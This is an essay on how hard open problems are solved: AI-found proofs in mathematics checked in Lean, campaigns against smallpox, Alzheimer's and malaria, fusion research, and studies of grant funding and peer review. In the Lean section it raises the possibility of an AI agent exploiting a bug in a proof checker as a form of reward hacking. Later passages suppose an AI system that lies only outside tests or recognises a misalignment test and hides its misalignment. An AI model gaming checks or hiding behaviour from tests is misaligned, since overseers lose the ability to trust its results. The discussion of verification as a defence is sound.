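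The result has held up since, with some complications. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, but its rules require two years in print and general acceptance before it awards a prize, and OpenAI doesn't intend to claim this one. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's written paper and its computer-checked proof don't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the computer version solves the problem and the paper contains something else. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The harder version, with no outside force, is still uncertain. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page paper on it on 20 November, but without a data file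 that readers need to check a key step.

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. Hilbert put it on his list of problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute put it on its own list a century later.

Less famous problems give a better idea of how often AI succeeds, because people have recorded some of the failures too. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom, a British mathematician, began collecting them on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports several attempts on the collection:

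- In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 problems marked as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others.
- In May another DeepMind team tried 353 open problems that somebody had already written in formal logic. Its best agent solved nine, at a few hundred dollars per problem.
- Later that month OpenAI announced a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, which most mathematicians had believed. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

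The agent solved nine of the 353 Erdős problems, or about 2.5 percent. At AI Impacts' rate, solving that share would take more than four years. The comparison is rough because many Erdős problems are obscure and some may never have received a serious attempt. Most are also in areas of mathematics that suit language models. The agent failed on 97 percent of the problems, although developers have released stronger models since May.

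Mathematicians published the nine forgotten solutions in the ordinary way and then lost track of them, because nobody had the job of keeping a list until Bloom made one for his own convenience. On Christmas morning 2025, two young enthusiasts announced what they believed was the first Erdős problem solved by AI alone. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper.

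In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers at once. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, discusses them. About 45 percent came with some code for checking the proof by computer. By mid-November nobody had yet systematically run the tests that would show what this code proves, and three of the papers without code had been withdrawn because of a sign error. Later in October the company announced three more results. It published the AI's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, the subject of a Millennium problem, and OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists decides whether it is correct.

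Even if a fair number of these claims fail, the 117-year half-life is probably no longer a sensible forecast for mathematics. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems". Their praise is more credible because they also warn that a rush to put all of mathematics into computer code could do lasting damage. Hisano and Sornette now seem to have been right to doubt that the rate is fixed. Nobody can estimate the new rate from a few months in which companies chose which successes to announce.

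### Why a machine can check a proof

AI has advanced so fast in mathematics partly because a proof is much easier to check than to find. Finding one may take a century of failed attempts. The finished proof is a finite list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier steps or from the axioms by fixed rules, so checking it doesn't require knowing where it came from. Lean is a programming language in which people write proofs so that a computer can check them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, tests every step against basic logical axioms. An AI system can therefore produce thousands of bad arguments with little harm, because the kernel rejects them.

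Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was an extreme test. He published 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read, and a four-page note in which he admitted that his own summary of some parts "might make zero sense". A day later the volunteers and organisations around Lean certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they checked:

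1. The Lean statement of the hypothesis really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found on their own machines.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid according to Lean's kernel and several other checkers, some of them written by outsiders in different programming languages.

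The third and fourth checks matter more when an AI system has written the proof. Checkers are software and have bugs, and AI models have become very good at finding them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people began to wonder whether an agent might exploit a bug in the checker instead of proving the theorem, which would be a form of reward hacking. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unprompted, but he had built a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. The community used this checker on Alpöge's code and ran the checks on an inert copy that no malicious code in the original could affect.

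Nobody had to trust Claude or understand its argument to accept the result. Yet what worries Leike and Carlsmith about alignment is work that people can't follow, from a system that outperforms them. In mathematics, such work has so far left people with less understanding of why a result is true, but with very little doubt that it is. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, in Hindustan Times, reports that James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told *The New York Times* he was 98 or 99 percent sure the proof was right. He also said, "We really wanted to know why it was true."

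Most fields have nothing like the kernel. The same article points out that no software can certify an unexplained answer in medicine or materials science, and for now alignment is in the same position. If an AI system proposed a training method for making models honest, researchers could only test the results, and a model that lies only outside the tests would pass. Some parts of the problem may turn out to be mathematical, and Lean would help a great deal with those. Somebody would still have to make the first of the four checks, confirming that the theorem is the one people need. That was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had agreed on the statement for generations, but alignment researchers are still arguing about what the statement should be.

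Producing papers faster can make things worse if there is no reliable way to check them. Bloom says that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages in which an AI has generated, checked and written up the proof, and which no human has read or will read. In mathematics, a journal could at least ask for Lean code. A journal that received a thousand AI-written papers on alignment would have to find people able to judge them, and a correct solution could wait years for review.

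## How have long-open problems in medicine and physics progressed?

A mathematician needs little more than a salary to work on a conjecture, and nobody has to direct the work. Problems in medicine and physics often need hospitals, factories or very large machines, so governments, companies and charities have to decide how far to organise the research rather than leave it to researchers' own interests. The table compares six cases in which they decided differently.

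| Problem | When work began | Who paid | Did a body have the job of solving it? | Was success easy to recognise? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer | Before 1900; the US campaign dates from 1971 | Governments, drug companies, charities | Yes, in the US: the National Cancer Institute, though much of its money goes out as competitive grants | Yes, in survival and death rates, but only after years | US death rate 34 percent below its 1991 peak by 2023; still over 600,000 deaths a year |
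| Alzheimer's disease | 1906 | Mainly the US government and drug companies | Partly: a US plan of 2012 set a goal for 2025, but grant panels and companies chose the projects | No: decline is slow and varies between patients | Two antibodies that modestly slow the decline |
| Fusion energy | About 1951 | Governments, and lately private investors | Yes, several, including the international ITER project | Yes: compare the energy released with the energy supplied | More energy out of a fuel pellet than the lasers put in (2022); no power station |
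| Malaria vaccine | 1980s | GSK, the US Army, the Gates Foundation | From 1999: the Malaria Vaccine Initiative | Yes, given a large trial | A vaccine that prevents about a third of cases over four years, which the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended in 2021 |
| Smallpox | Vaccine in 1796; WHO's main programme in 1967 | Affected countries, WHO, the US, the Soviet Union | Yes: a unit at WHO | Yes: cases stop | Last natural case in 1977; WHO declared eradication in 1980 |
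| Simulating the human brain | 2013 | The EU and its member states | Yes: the Human Brain Project | No: scientists disagreed about what a simulation should do | Brain atlases and shared computing tools; no simulated human brain |

Smallpox is the only one of the six problems that has been completely solved. Smallpox, Alzheimer's disease and the malaria vaccine together give the best idea of what an organised effort can and can't add.

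### A known vaccine and an organisation to deliver it

The English doctor Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the disease killed about two million people in 1967. For much of that time the main obstacle was delivery. The vaccine spoiled in hot climates, and smallpox could spread back from neighbouring countries after a country had eliminated it. In the 1950s researchers in London solved the first problem with a freeze-dried vaccine that survived the heat. Solving the second required many countries to act together, which laboratories could not arrange.

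WHO adopted smallpox eradication as a goal in 1959, after a Soviet proposal, but gave it little money. In 1966 its member states narrowly agreed to a special budget of about $2.4 million a year, and the intensified programme began the next year under the American epidemiologist Donald Henderson. He planned to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population in each affected country. But in late 1966 William Foege, an American doctor who was short of vaccine in eastern Nigeria, had used less vaccine by looking for outbreaks and vaccinating the people around each one. Transmission there stopped within months, although about half the population remained unvaccinated. Henderson's staff spread this method to other countries, including India, where mass vaccination had failed to stop the disease. The programme cost about $300 million, roughly two-thirds of it from the affected countries.

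The organisers didn't know the best method when they started, but they could copy a good idea from one country to dozens of others. They were also lucky that no animal carries smallpox, nearly every patient has a visible rash, and survivors are immune. Above all, they had a working vaccine. Smallpox eradication is therefore good evidence that an organisation can finish a job once the main tool exists, but much weaker evidence that it can invent the tool.

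### One theory of Alzheimer's disease

In 1906 the German psychiatrist Alois Alzheimer described abnormal clumps and tangles in the brain of a woman who had died with dementia. The clumps consist largely of a protein fragment called amyloid beta. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that a build-up of amyloid starts Alzheimer's disease, and that the tangles, the death of brain cells and the dementia follow from it. They had good evidence from genetics. Some families with mutations in the gene for amyloid's parent protein develop the disease unusually early, and so do many people with Down's syndrome, who have an extra copy of that gene.

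The amyloid hypothesis gave drug companies a target, and they spent decades testing drugs that reduce amyloid production or clear amyloid away. Most failed, and at least one made patients worse. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in *STAT* that scientists with other ideas blamed the hypothesis's supporters for holding up the field. They told her that journals and funders had rejected their papers and proposals because their work wasn't about amyloid.

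It is hard to know how much this delayed progress. The genetic evidence made amyloid a reasonable first target, and some of the alternatives have also failed. Several companies tested antibodies against tau, the protein in the tangles, without success. In November 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide, its diabetes and obesity drug, had not slowed the disease in trials with about 3,800 people. Still, these trials mostly came decades after 1992, and funders could have paid for more early work on other ideas while the amyloid drugs were failing.

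The amyloid approach did eventually produce drugs that slow the decline of people with Alzheimer's disease. Eisai and Biogen reported a trial in 2022 in which 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's received either the antibody lecanemab or a placebo for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of symptoms, the placebo group got worse by 1.66 points and the lecanemab group by 1.21. The lecanemab group declined 27 percent less, but the difference was only 0.45 points, and estimates of the smallest change a doctor would notice start at about one point. Eli Lilly's donanemab slowed decline by 22 to 36 percent, depending on the scale and the group of patients. Both drugs can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain.

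Both antibodies clear most of the amyloid visible on brain scans, yet the patients continue to decline. Treatment may have to start earlier, as supporters of the hypothesis argue, or amyloid may be only part of the cause. Either way, plaques are a poor measure of whether a patient is benefiting. The US Food and Drug Administration nevertheless approved an earlier antibody, aducanumab, in 2021 on the grounds that clearing plaques was reasonably likely to help patients. One of the drug's two main trials had failed, and the agency's outside advisers had recommended against approval. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

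The US government's national plan set a goal of preventing and effectively treating Alzheimer's disease by 2025. Annual federal research funding rose from about half a billion dollars to nearly four billion, but the deadline passed without prevention or an effective treatment. A goal and a large budget don't amount to a dedicated effort if nobody has the authority to stop one line of work and start another. But a director with that authority might not have chosen better in 1995, when amyloid looked like the strongest lead.

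### A vaccine without paying customers

The malaria vaccine faced a different difficulty. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, mostly young children in Africa whose families can't pay much for a vaccine. The company that is now GSK worked with the US Army, which wanted to protect its soldiers, and in 1987 they created the vaccine RTS,S by attaching part of a malaria protein to a protein from the hepatitis B virus. A decade later they reported that an improved version had protected six of seven volunteers who let infected mosquitoes bite them.

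An army and a company that sells to travellers had little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars testing the vaccine in African children. In 1999 the Gates Foundation funded the creation of the Malaria Vaccine Initiative at PATH, a non-profit health organisation, and in 2001 the initiative and GSK agreed to develop RTS,S for children. The foundation eventually gave more than $200 million towards the work, and GSK spent more than that. Between 2009 and 2014, GSK and the initiative tested the vaccine on 15,459 infants and young children in seven African countries. Among children at least five months old at the start, four doses prevented about 36 percent of malaria cases over four years.

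Even then, WHO wanted evidence that health services could deliver four doses, and it wanted to check safety signals from the trial before recommending the vaccine for general use. The pilot programmes in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi didn't start until 2019, and WHO recommended the vaccine in October 2021, 34 years after its creation. In 2023 WHO recommended a second vaccine, R21, which Oxford researchers had built on the same principle and which is cheaper to make.

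In this case, ordinary practice produced a promising candidate, but nobody in the usual system had a strong reason to finish it. The foundation needed to recognize that the next step was expensive, unprofitable and probably not very interesting to publish, and pay for it anyway. It didn't need a better scientific idea to do this.

### Campaigns that failed

Famous cases, like famous conjectures, are a bad sample because people often remember them for how they turned out. A fairer sample of eradication campaigns includes the failures. Since 1909, organisations have tried to eradicate at least seven human diseases: hookworm, yellow fever, yaws, malaria, smallpox, Guinea worm and polio. Only the smallpox campaign has succeeded so far, although the Guinea worm and polio campaigns have come close.

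WHO ran the malaria campaign from 1955, largely by spraying houses with DDT to kill mosquitoes. The campaign cleared the disease from a number of countries, mostly in Europe and the Americas. But mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, governments tired of paying, and in 1969 WHO gave up worldwide eradication as a near-term goal. WHO was then two years into the smallpox programme, which succeeded. The results probably differed more because of the diseases and the available tools than because of how committed anyone was.

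The Human Brain Project had a different weakness, which was that neuroscientists had never agreed on what a simulated brain should be able to do. Even a finished simulation might not have settled whether the project had succeeded. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had told an audience in 2009 that scientists could build a detailed simulation of a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the EU chose the project as one of two flagships, each with a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade. In July 2014 neuroscientists complained in an open letter, which hundreds eventually signed, that the project was too narrow and badly run. A mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism, and the project replaced its leadership structure and moved towards building databases and computing tools for other researchers. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced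 a useful atlas of the human brain, and some of its researchers now build models of individual patients' brains to help plan epilepsy surgery.

Dedicated efforts look worse than they should in one respect, because they have deadlines. In 1950, nobody set a 1975 deadline for researchers with ordinary grants to cure Alzheimer's disease, so they could not be said to have missed one.

### Counting the research behind inventions

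In the 1960s the US Department of Defense, which had spent about $10 billion on science and technology since the Second World War, systematically studied which kinds of research had been useful to it. For *Project Hindsight* (1969), teams of military and civilian specialists examined 20 weapons and other systems, including missiles, sea mines, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. They compared each with the system it replaced, if there was one, and looked for science or technology that the older design hadn't used. They then used files and interviews to trace each new item back to whoever first had the idea.

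The teams counted "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it. They documented 710 and estimated that a more thorough search would have found two or three times as many. About 61 percent of the events were aimed at the needs of a specific weapon system. In the now-famous breakdown, 91 percent of the events were technology and 9 percent were science. Only 0.3 percent were undirected science, research that aims to expand knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem.

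These figures seem to strongly favour dedicated work. So does the finding that about 95 percent of the new knowledge in the Department's weapons came from work it had supported directly or indirectly, though it had paid for a little over 60 percent of the relevant American research in the period. Scientists were furious. An early version of the report concluded that recent undirected science had contributed very little. After officials at the National Science Foundation and the White House science office expressed concern, the Department softened this to say that science had contributed most when it was oriented towards a need.

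The detailed findings are less one-sided than the headline. Many of the systems depended on four groups of scientific advances: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. Most of that research was independent of any particular weapon, although the people guiding it knew well what design engineers needed. The teams also found that a significant number of important contributions came from outside the group of recognised experts. In a sample of these cases, the researcher's peers had disagreed with the approach that eventually proved useful, and the researcher had left the group and found money elsewhere. The Department of Defense concluded that every field needs more than one source of funding, and critics of the amyloid hypothesis would presumably agree.

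The study's design also kept the scientific share low, because it covered only contributions made after 1945 and counted only what was new since the previous system. In their 1967 *Science* article, *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson compared new weapons with ones from 10 to 20 years earlier. Only about 10 percent of the innovations behind the improvement had existed when engineers designed the earlier system. A new radar depends on Maxwell's equations, for example, but the study didn't count them because they were far too old. The Department recognised this limitation and warned readers not to treat the findings as a judgement on fundamental research. Federal officials at the time also doubted that the results had any direct bearing on the usefulness of basic research in general, according to *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, a report in *Physics Today*.

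The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, replied with *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The study traced the research and development behind five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramic materials used in early computer memory), the video recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a chemical technique for trapping unstable molecules). It covered events from as early as the 1850s until each innovation first appeared. About 70 percent of the events were nonmission research, which seeks understanding without special regard for its use. Another 20 percent were research for a specific application, and 10 percent were development.

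The longer look-back explains only part of the difference between 0.3 and 70 percent. In TRACES, about 70 percent of the nonmission events had ended 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38 percent of the mission-oriented ones. Suppose there are 100 events, split as in TRACES into 70 nonmission, 20 mission-oriented and 10 development events. A 20-year limit would exclude 49 of the nonmission events and about 8 of the mission-oriented ones. If all ten development events were recent enough to stay, 21 of the 43 events left would be nonmission. The limit would therefore lower the nonmission share from 70 to about 50 percent, which is still far above 0.3 percent.

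Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the studies' definitions and choice of cases. For example, a physicist might study magnetic ceramics in a defence laboratory because its managers expect such materials to be useful in some future radar. If she has no specific device in mind, TRACES could count her work as nonmission research. Project Hindsight could count the same work as directed, because it belongs to a larger programme with a military purpose. Project Hindsight also looked at what made a missile better than the last one, while TRACES looked at where an entirely new thing had come from. We would expect older and less practical research to matter more in TRACES. Both studies gave every event the same weight, so the invention of the transistor counted the same as an improved bearing.

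### Medicine and its own percentages

Two American physicians, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, thought that lessons from weapons might not apply to medicine. Their 1976 study in *Science* started from the ten most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease, such as open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, describe how they worked:

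1. Forty physicians suggested advances, and another 40 to 50 specialists voted for the most important.
2. Comroe and Dripps, with help from 144 consultants, listed 137 bodies of knowledge that doctors had needed first. For open-heart surgery, these included blood typing, anaesthesia and drugs to prevent clotting.
3. They examined about 4,000 articles and selected 529 as essential to one or more of the advances.
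4. They classified each article by its author's purpose and by the type of research.

Comroe and Dripps found that 41 percent of the essential articles had no clinical purpose when their authors wrote them, and that 62 percent of the entries in their classification were basic research. The second figure, which people often quote as evidence for letting scientists follow their curiosity, includes research with a clinical aim. Comroe and Dripps counted research as basic if it tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, even if the author was trying to cure a disease. Research with a clinical aim made up 25 of the 62 percentage points, so their figure for research without one is about 40 percent, between Project Hindsight's and TRACES's. Even this depends on a generous rule, since one brief mention of an interest in treating a disease was enough for an article to count as clinical.

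Smith (1987), in *Comroe and Dripps revisited*, criticised Comroe and Dripps's study as unscientific. Grant and colleagues later tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies, but gave up because they could find no consistent way to decide which knowledge was essential. A strict rule reduced every history to the same path from discovery through animal tests to human trials, while a looser one brought in statistics, engineering and almost anything else. Instead, they collected recent papers on five advances in newborn care, took the works those papers cited most often, and repeated this until they had four generations. They counted a paper as basic if it had appeared in a journal of basic research. Going back about 17 years, they found that only 2 to 21 percent of the research was basic.

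Grant and colleagues admit that this result is no more reliable than the others. More than a third of the papers were in journals without a classification, and a basic discovery may appear in a clinical journal. But their data show how the look-back period affects the result within a single study. For replacement surfactant, a substance that keeps premature babies' lungs open, basic research made up 8 percent of the newest generation of papers and 21 percent of the oldest. The share might well have kept rising if they had gone back further.

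Another of their examples is a treatment that many doctors didn't recognise or use for about twenty years after a successful trial. Giving steroids to a woman who is about to give birth prematurely helps the baby's lungs to mature. The idea came partly from Graham Liggins, a New Zealand doctor who was studying what starts labour in sheep, and he and a colleague published the trial in 1972. Most doctors didn't adopt the treatment until the 1990s, after researchers had combined the results of several trials in a single analysis.

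All these studies start from successes and work backwards, so they don't show how often either kind of research succeeds. If 61 percent of useful events came from work with a specific weapon in mind, that may be because such work is productive, or only because there was a lot of it. To find out, somebody would have to follow projects from the beginning, including the ones that led nowhere. A National Cancer Institute study that Grant and colleagues describe came a little closer by comparing ways of funding research, although it also started from successes. It traced 13 advances in cancer research and found that ordinary project grants and the institute's own laboratories were among the most effective sources.

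The studies are more consistent about timing. In Project Hindsight, directed basic research reached a weapon about nine years after its conception, while some of the undirected research took 20 years or more. TRACES found that nonmission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. It seems likely that organised efforts usually do the last decade or two of the work, using knowledge that other people gathered for other reasons. Managers can't always tell in advance whether that knowledge is sufficient. In at least three of the Hindsight cases, including the Lance missile, they began development after being assured that the necessary science and technology already existed, but the projects turned out to need a good deal more.

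### Part of a solution

When President Nixon asked Congress for more money for cancer research in January 1971, he called for the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and put people on the moon. He signed the National Cancer Act that December. The age-adjusted US cancer death rate kept rising until 1991. According to the American Cancer Society, it had fallen 34 percent by 2023, which means about 4.8 million fewer deaths than if it had stayed at its 1991 level. About 70 percent of patients now live at least five years after diagnosis, compared with about half in the mid-1970s.

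The Act deserves only part of the credit. Much of the fall came from people giving up smoking, and the American campaign against smoking was already under way in 1971. Some of the best treatments also began by accident. Cisplatin, which made most cases of advanced testicular cancer curable, came from a 1960s experiment on how electric fields affect bacteria, in which the platinum electrodes released compounds that stopped the cells from dividing. Turning this discovery into a treatment still took an organised effort, with years of clinical trials, many of them supported by the National Cancer Institute.

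The campaign against cancer has not produced a cure in more than fifty years, but it has helped prevent many deaths. Cancer is many diseases, and progress on one of them helps its patients even if the others remain incurable. Similarly, a malaria vaccine that prevents a third of cases is useful even though it doesn't prevent the rest.

Fusion is different, because a reactor that returns half the energy it consumes is of no use to an electricity company. On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy back. The laboratory had originally aimed to do this by 2012. It was a scientific success, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. ITER, the reactor that seven partners, including the EU, the US and China, are building in France, is supposed to release ten times the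 energy used to heat its fuel, but it won't produce electricity. Its managers once planned to switch it on in 2016. Under the schedule they presented in 2024, research operations begin in 2034 and full operation with fusion fuel begins in 2039.

Low funding is part of the reason fusion power hasn't arrived. In 1976, US government planners set out five possible budgets for fusion and warned that the lowest might never produce a working reactor. Actual spending later fell below that level. Fusion's history therefore shows that a government can assign people a problem without giving them enough money to solve it, and leaves open whether a fully funded effort would have succeeded.

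Fusion researchers can easily tell whether a machine releases more energy than it takes in. Success against smallpox was harder to confirm, because WHO had to establish that the disease had disappeared. Its staff kept searching for two years after the last natural case, and WHO offered $1,000 to anyone who reported a genuine new one. They could trust the result because being inspected doesn't change whether an infected person has a rash. A long search that finds no misalignment in an AI system would be much less convincing, since the system may recognise the test and hide its misalignment.

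## Do grants, peer review and publication favour the hardest problems?

Scientists who doubted the amyloid hypothesis complained that journals and funders rejected their work. Rejected researchers aren't neutral, and some of them presumably deserved rejection. Several groups have now produced better evidence by running experiments on peer review or tracking the results of large numbers of grants.

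In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work, but thought the third, altering a chosen gene in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop that project. He put nearly all his effort into it instead. By 1984 he had strong evidence that it worked, and the reviewers of his renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) recounts this history and includes Capecchi's comment that without good data in time his NIH funding would have ended abruptly.

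Grant reviewers can reward only what they can assess, which favours proposals that extend earlier work. Such a proposal comes with preliminary results, a familiar method and a believable timetable, all of which a reviewer can check. A proposal to attack a question that nobody knows how to start on has none of these, and a reviewer who expects it to fail will usually be right. If the researcher gets the money anyway, she has three to five years before a panel looks at her publications and decides whether to continue her funding.

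Suppose a safe project has an 80 percent chance of producing a paper each year, and a hard one has a 5 percent chance each year of producing its single result. Over a four-year grant, the safe project yields about three papers on average and almost certainly at least one, while the hard project has a 19 percent chance of yielding anything. If the hard project's result would be worth a hundred ordinary papers, its expected value is still nearly six times that of the safe project. But the researcher who chooses it has an 81 percent chance of facing the renewal panel with nothing. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the hard project can lose without anyone being foolish or dishonest. The effect builds up over time, because the researchers who keep their grants train the students and sit on the next panels.

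### How reviewers score unusual proposals

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues persuaded an American medical school to let them redesign one of its grant competitions. The school asked for short proposals on diseases of the hormone system and received 150. The researchers gave each of 142 faculty members 15 randomly chosen proposals, with the names removed, and asked them to score each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10.

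To measure novelty, they had a librarian tag each proposal with standard medical keywords, then counted the pairs of keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. More novel proposals generally got lower scores, though a little novelty helped and most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. A straight-line fit, which only approximates this pattern, puts the gap between the least and the most novel proposals at 2.67 points, about one standard deviation of all the scores.

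Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so the study is also good evidence that specialists mark harder. Evaluators whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it roughly a point lower than those furthest from it. The evidence on novelty is weaker, because novelty couldn't be assigned at random. Boudreau and colleagues controlled for each applicant's record, the topic and the length of the proposal, but they had this information for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. They also say they can't rule out that very novel proposals have worse prospects. If they do, the reviewers were right about the individual proposals, but a funder with a hundred grants to give might still want to support several of them, since one success like Capecchi's can make up for many failures.

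### How much depends on luck

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest, have twice tested how consistent its reviewing is. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. The conference had grown more than fivefold by 2021, when Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the test with 882 papers, as they describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23 percent.

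That figure makes the decisions look more consistent than they were for accepted papers, because it includes all the papers that both committees rejected and 118 that were withdrawn. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, but only 99 were on both lists, so about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected with different reviewers. If both committees had picked at random, they would have agreed on about 45. For the talks and other special slots that make a young researcher's reputation, one committee chose 29 papers and the other 25, with three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that a more selective conference would be even more arbitrary.

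Noise in peer review favours people who submit often, even though it isn't a bias against hard problems. If each paper has an even chance of acceptance, someone who submits six has a 1 in 64 chance of having none accepted, while someone who spent the same years on one paper has a 1 in 2 chance, at least until she can resubmit it.

Still, reviewers' scores do partly predict how productive a grant will be. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the scores of more than 130,000 grants that NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008 with the research that followed. Among applicants with similar records in the same field, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 7 percent fewer papers, 15 percent fewer citations and 19 percent fewer very highly cited papers. The last figure is evidence against the view that panels cannot recognise important work. *NIH peer review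 percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reanalysed the same data and found that scores accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in productivity. Both findings can be true, because the tendency is real across thousands of grants but too weak to be much help in predicting which of two funded proposals will do better.

Both analyses cover only grants that NIH funded. If its panels had rejected every proposal on the hardest questions, the scores of the funded grants could still have predicted citations just as well.

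### Longer grants and more flops

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso chose to study the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American organisation, because it funds research differently from NIH. While NIH pays for projects that the applicant has planned in detail, HHMI supports individual scientists, usually for at least two five-year terms, and lets them drop projects that aren't working. Its first review is lenient, and a scientist who fails a review gets two more years of funding to wind down.

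Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still depended on NIH funding. They weighted the second group so that its earlier record resembled the first group's. They estimate that an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent, and the number among the most-cited 1 percent of papers by 96 percent. It also raised the number of flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything the scientist had published before the appointment, by 35 percent. The HHMI scientists also changed topics more and worked on newer ones.

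HHMI doesn't choose scientists at random, and it funds them generously, so selection and money probably explain part of their extra success. They are a poor explanation for the extra flops, which look more like the result of taking bigger risks. When HHMI scientists also applied for NIH grants, the NIH panels scored them worse on average than the prize winners.

### Has science as a whole become less adventurous?

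If reviewers had been steering researchers towards safe questions for decades, the published record might show it. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become steadily less disruptive since the Second World War. *In search of innovative potential* recounts that their analysis of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents found the decline in every discipline and started a public debate about whether science was stagnating.

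*Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index* explains their measure, which is meant to capture whether a paper makes its own sources obsolete. It is calculated from the papers published in the following five years. F is the number that cite the paper but none of its sources, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the sources. The index is (F − B) / (F + B + R), which ranges from −1 to 1. If F = 8, B = 2 and R = 10, the index is 0.3.

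A paper without references can't have any B or R, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a software bug had hidden nearly a million papers that scored 1 from a chart in the original study, although the averages still included them. When they removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared. They then used another database to check 100 papers that scored 1 and supposedly had no references, and found that 93 had references missing from the original database. Such gaps are more common in older records, so Holst and colleagues argue that the decline mostly reflects better record-keeping.

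Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, blame their critics' database. About a fifth of the entries they could match were not research. The database included 456 *For Dummies* guides, for example, which have no references. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues looked up, 48 were also in the original study's main database, which had the correct references for 45 of them. Park and colleagues also applied their critics' statistical correction, and disruptiveness still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. For comparison, an average paper scores 0.040 and a Nobel-winning one 0.131.

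Some decline probably remains after the corrections, though its size depends heavily on the data, and Park and colleagues are defending their own result. Even a large decline would be weak evidence against peer review, because scientists may have made the easier discoveries already and students now need longer to learn what is known. The index also does not measure difficulty. Mathematicians who cite OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof will often cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa as well, so the proof could easily get a low score. Park and colleagues also mention several studies that found disruptiveness rising in young fields, including AI.

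### Too many papers and too few readers

Alignment researchers who want a peer-reviewed paper often submit it to a machine learning conference, where careful reviewers are now scarce. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites organisers' figures showing that ICLR, one of the large conferences, had 19,525 valid submissions in 2026 and 76,139 reviews, nearly four for each paper. AI systems can now produce a complete paper, and some reviewers use AI to write their reviews.

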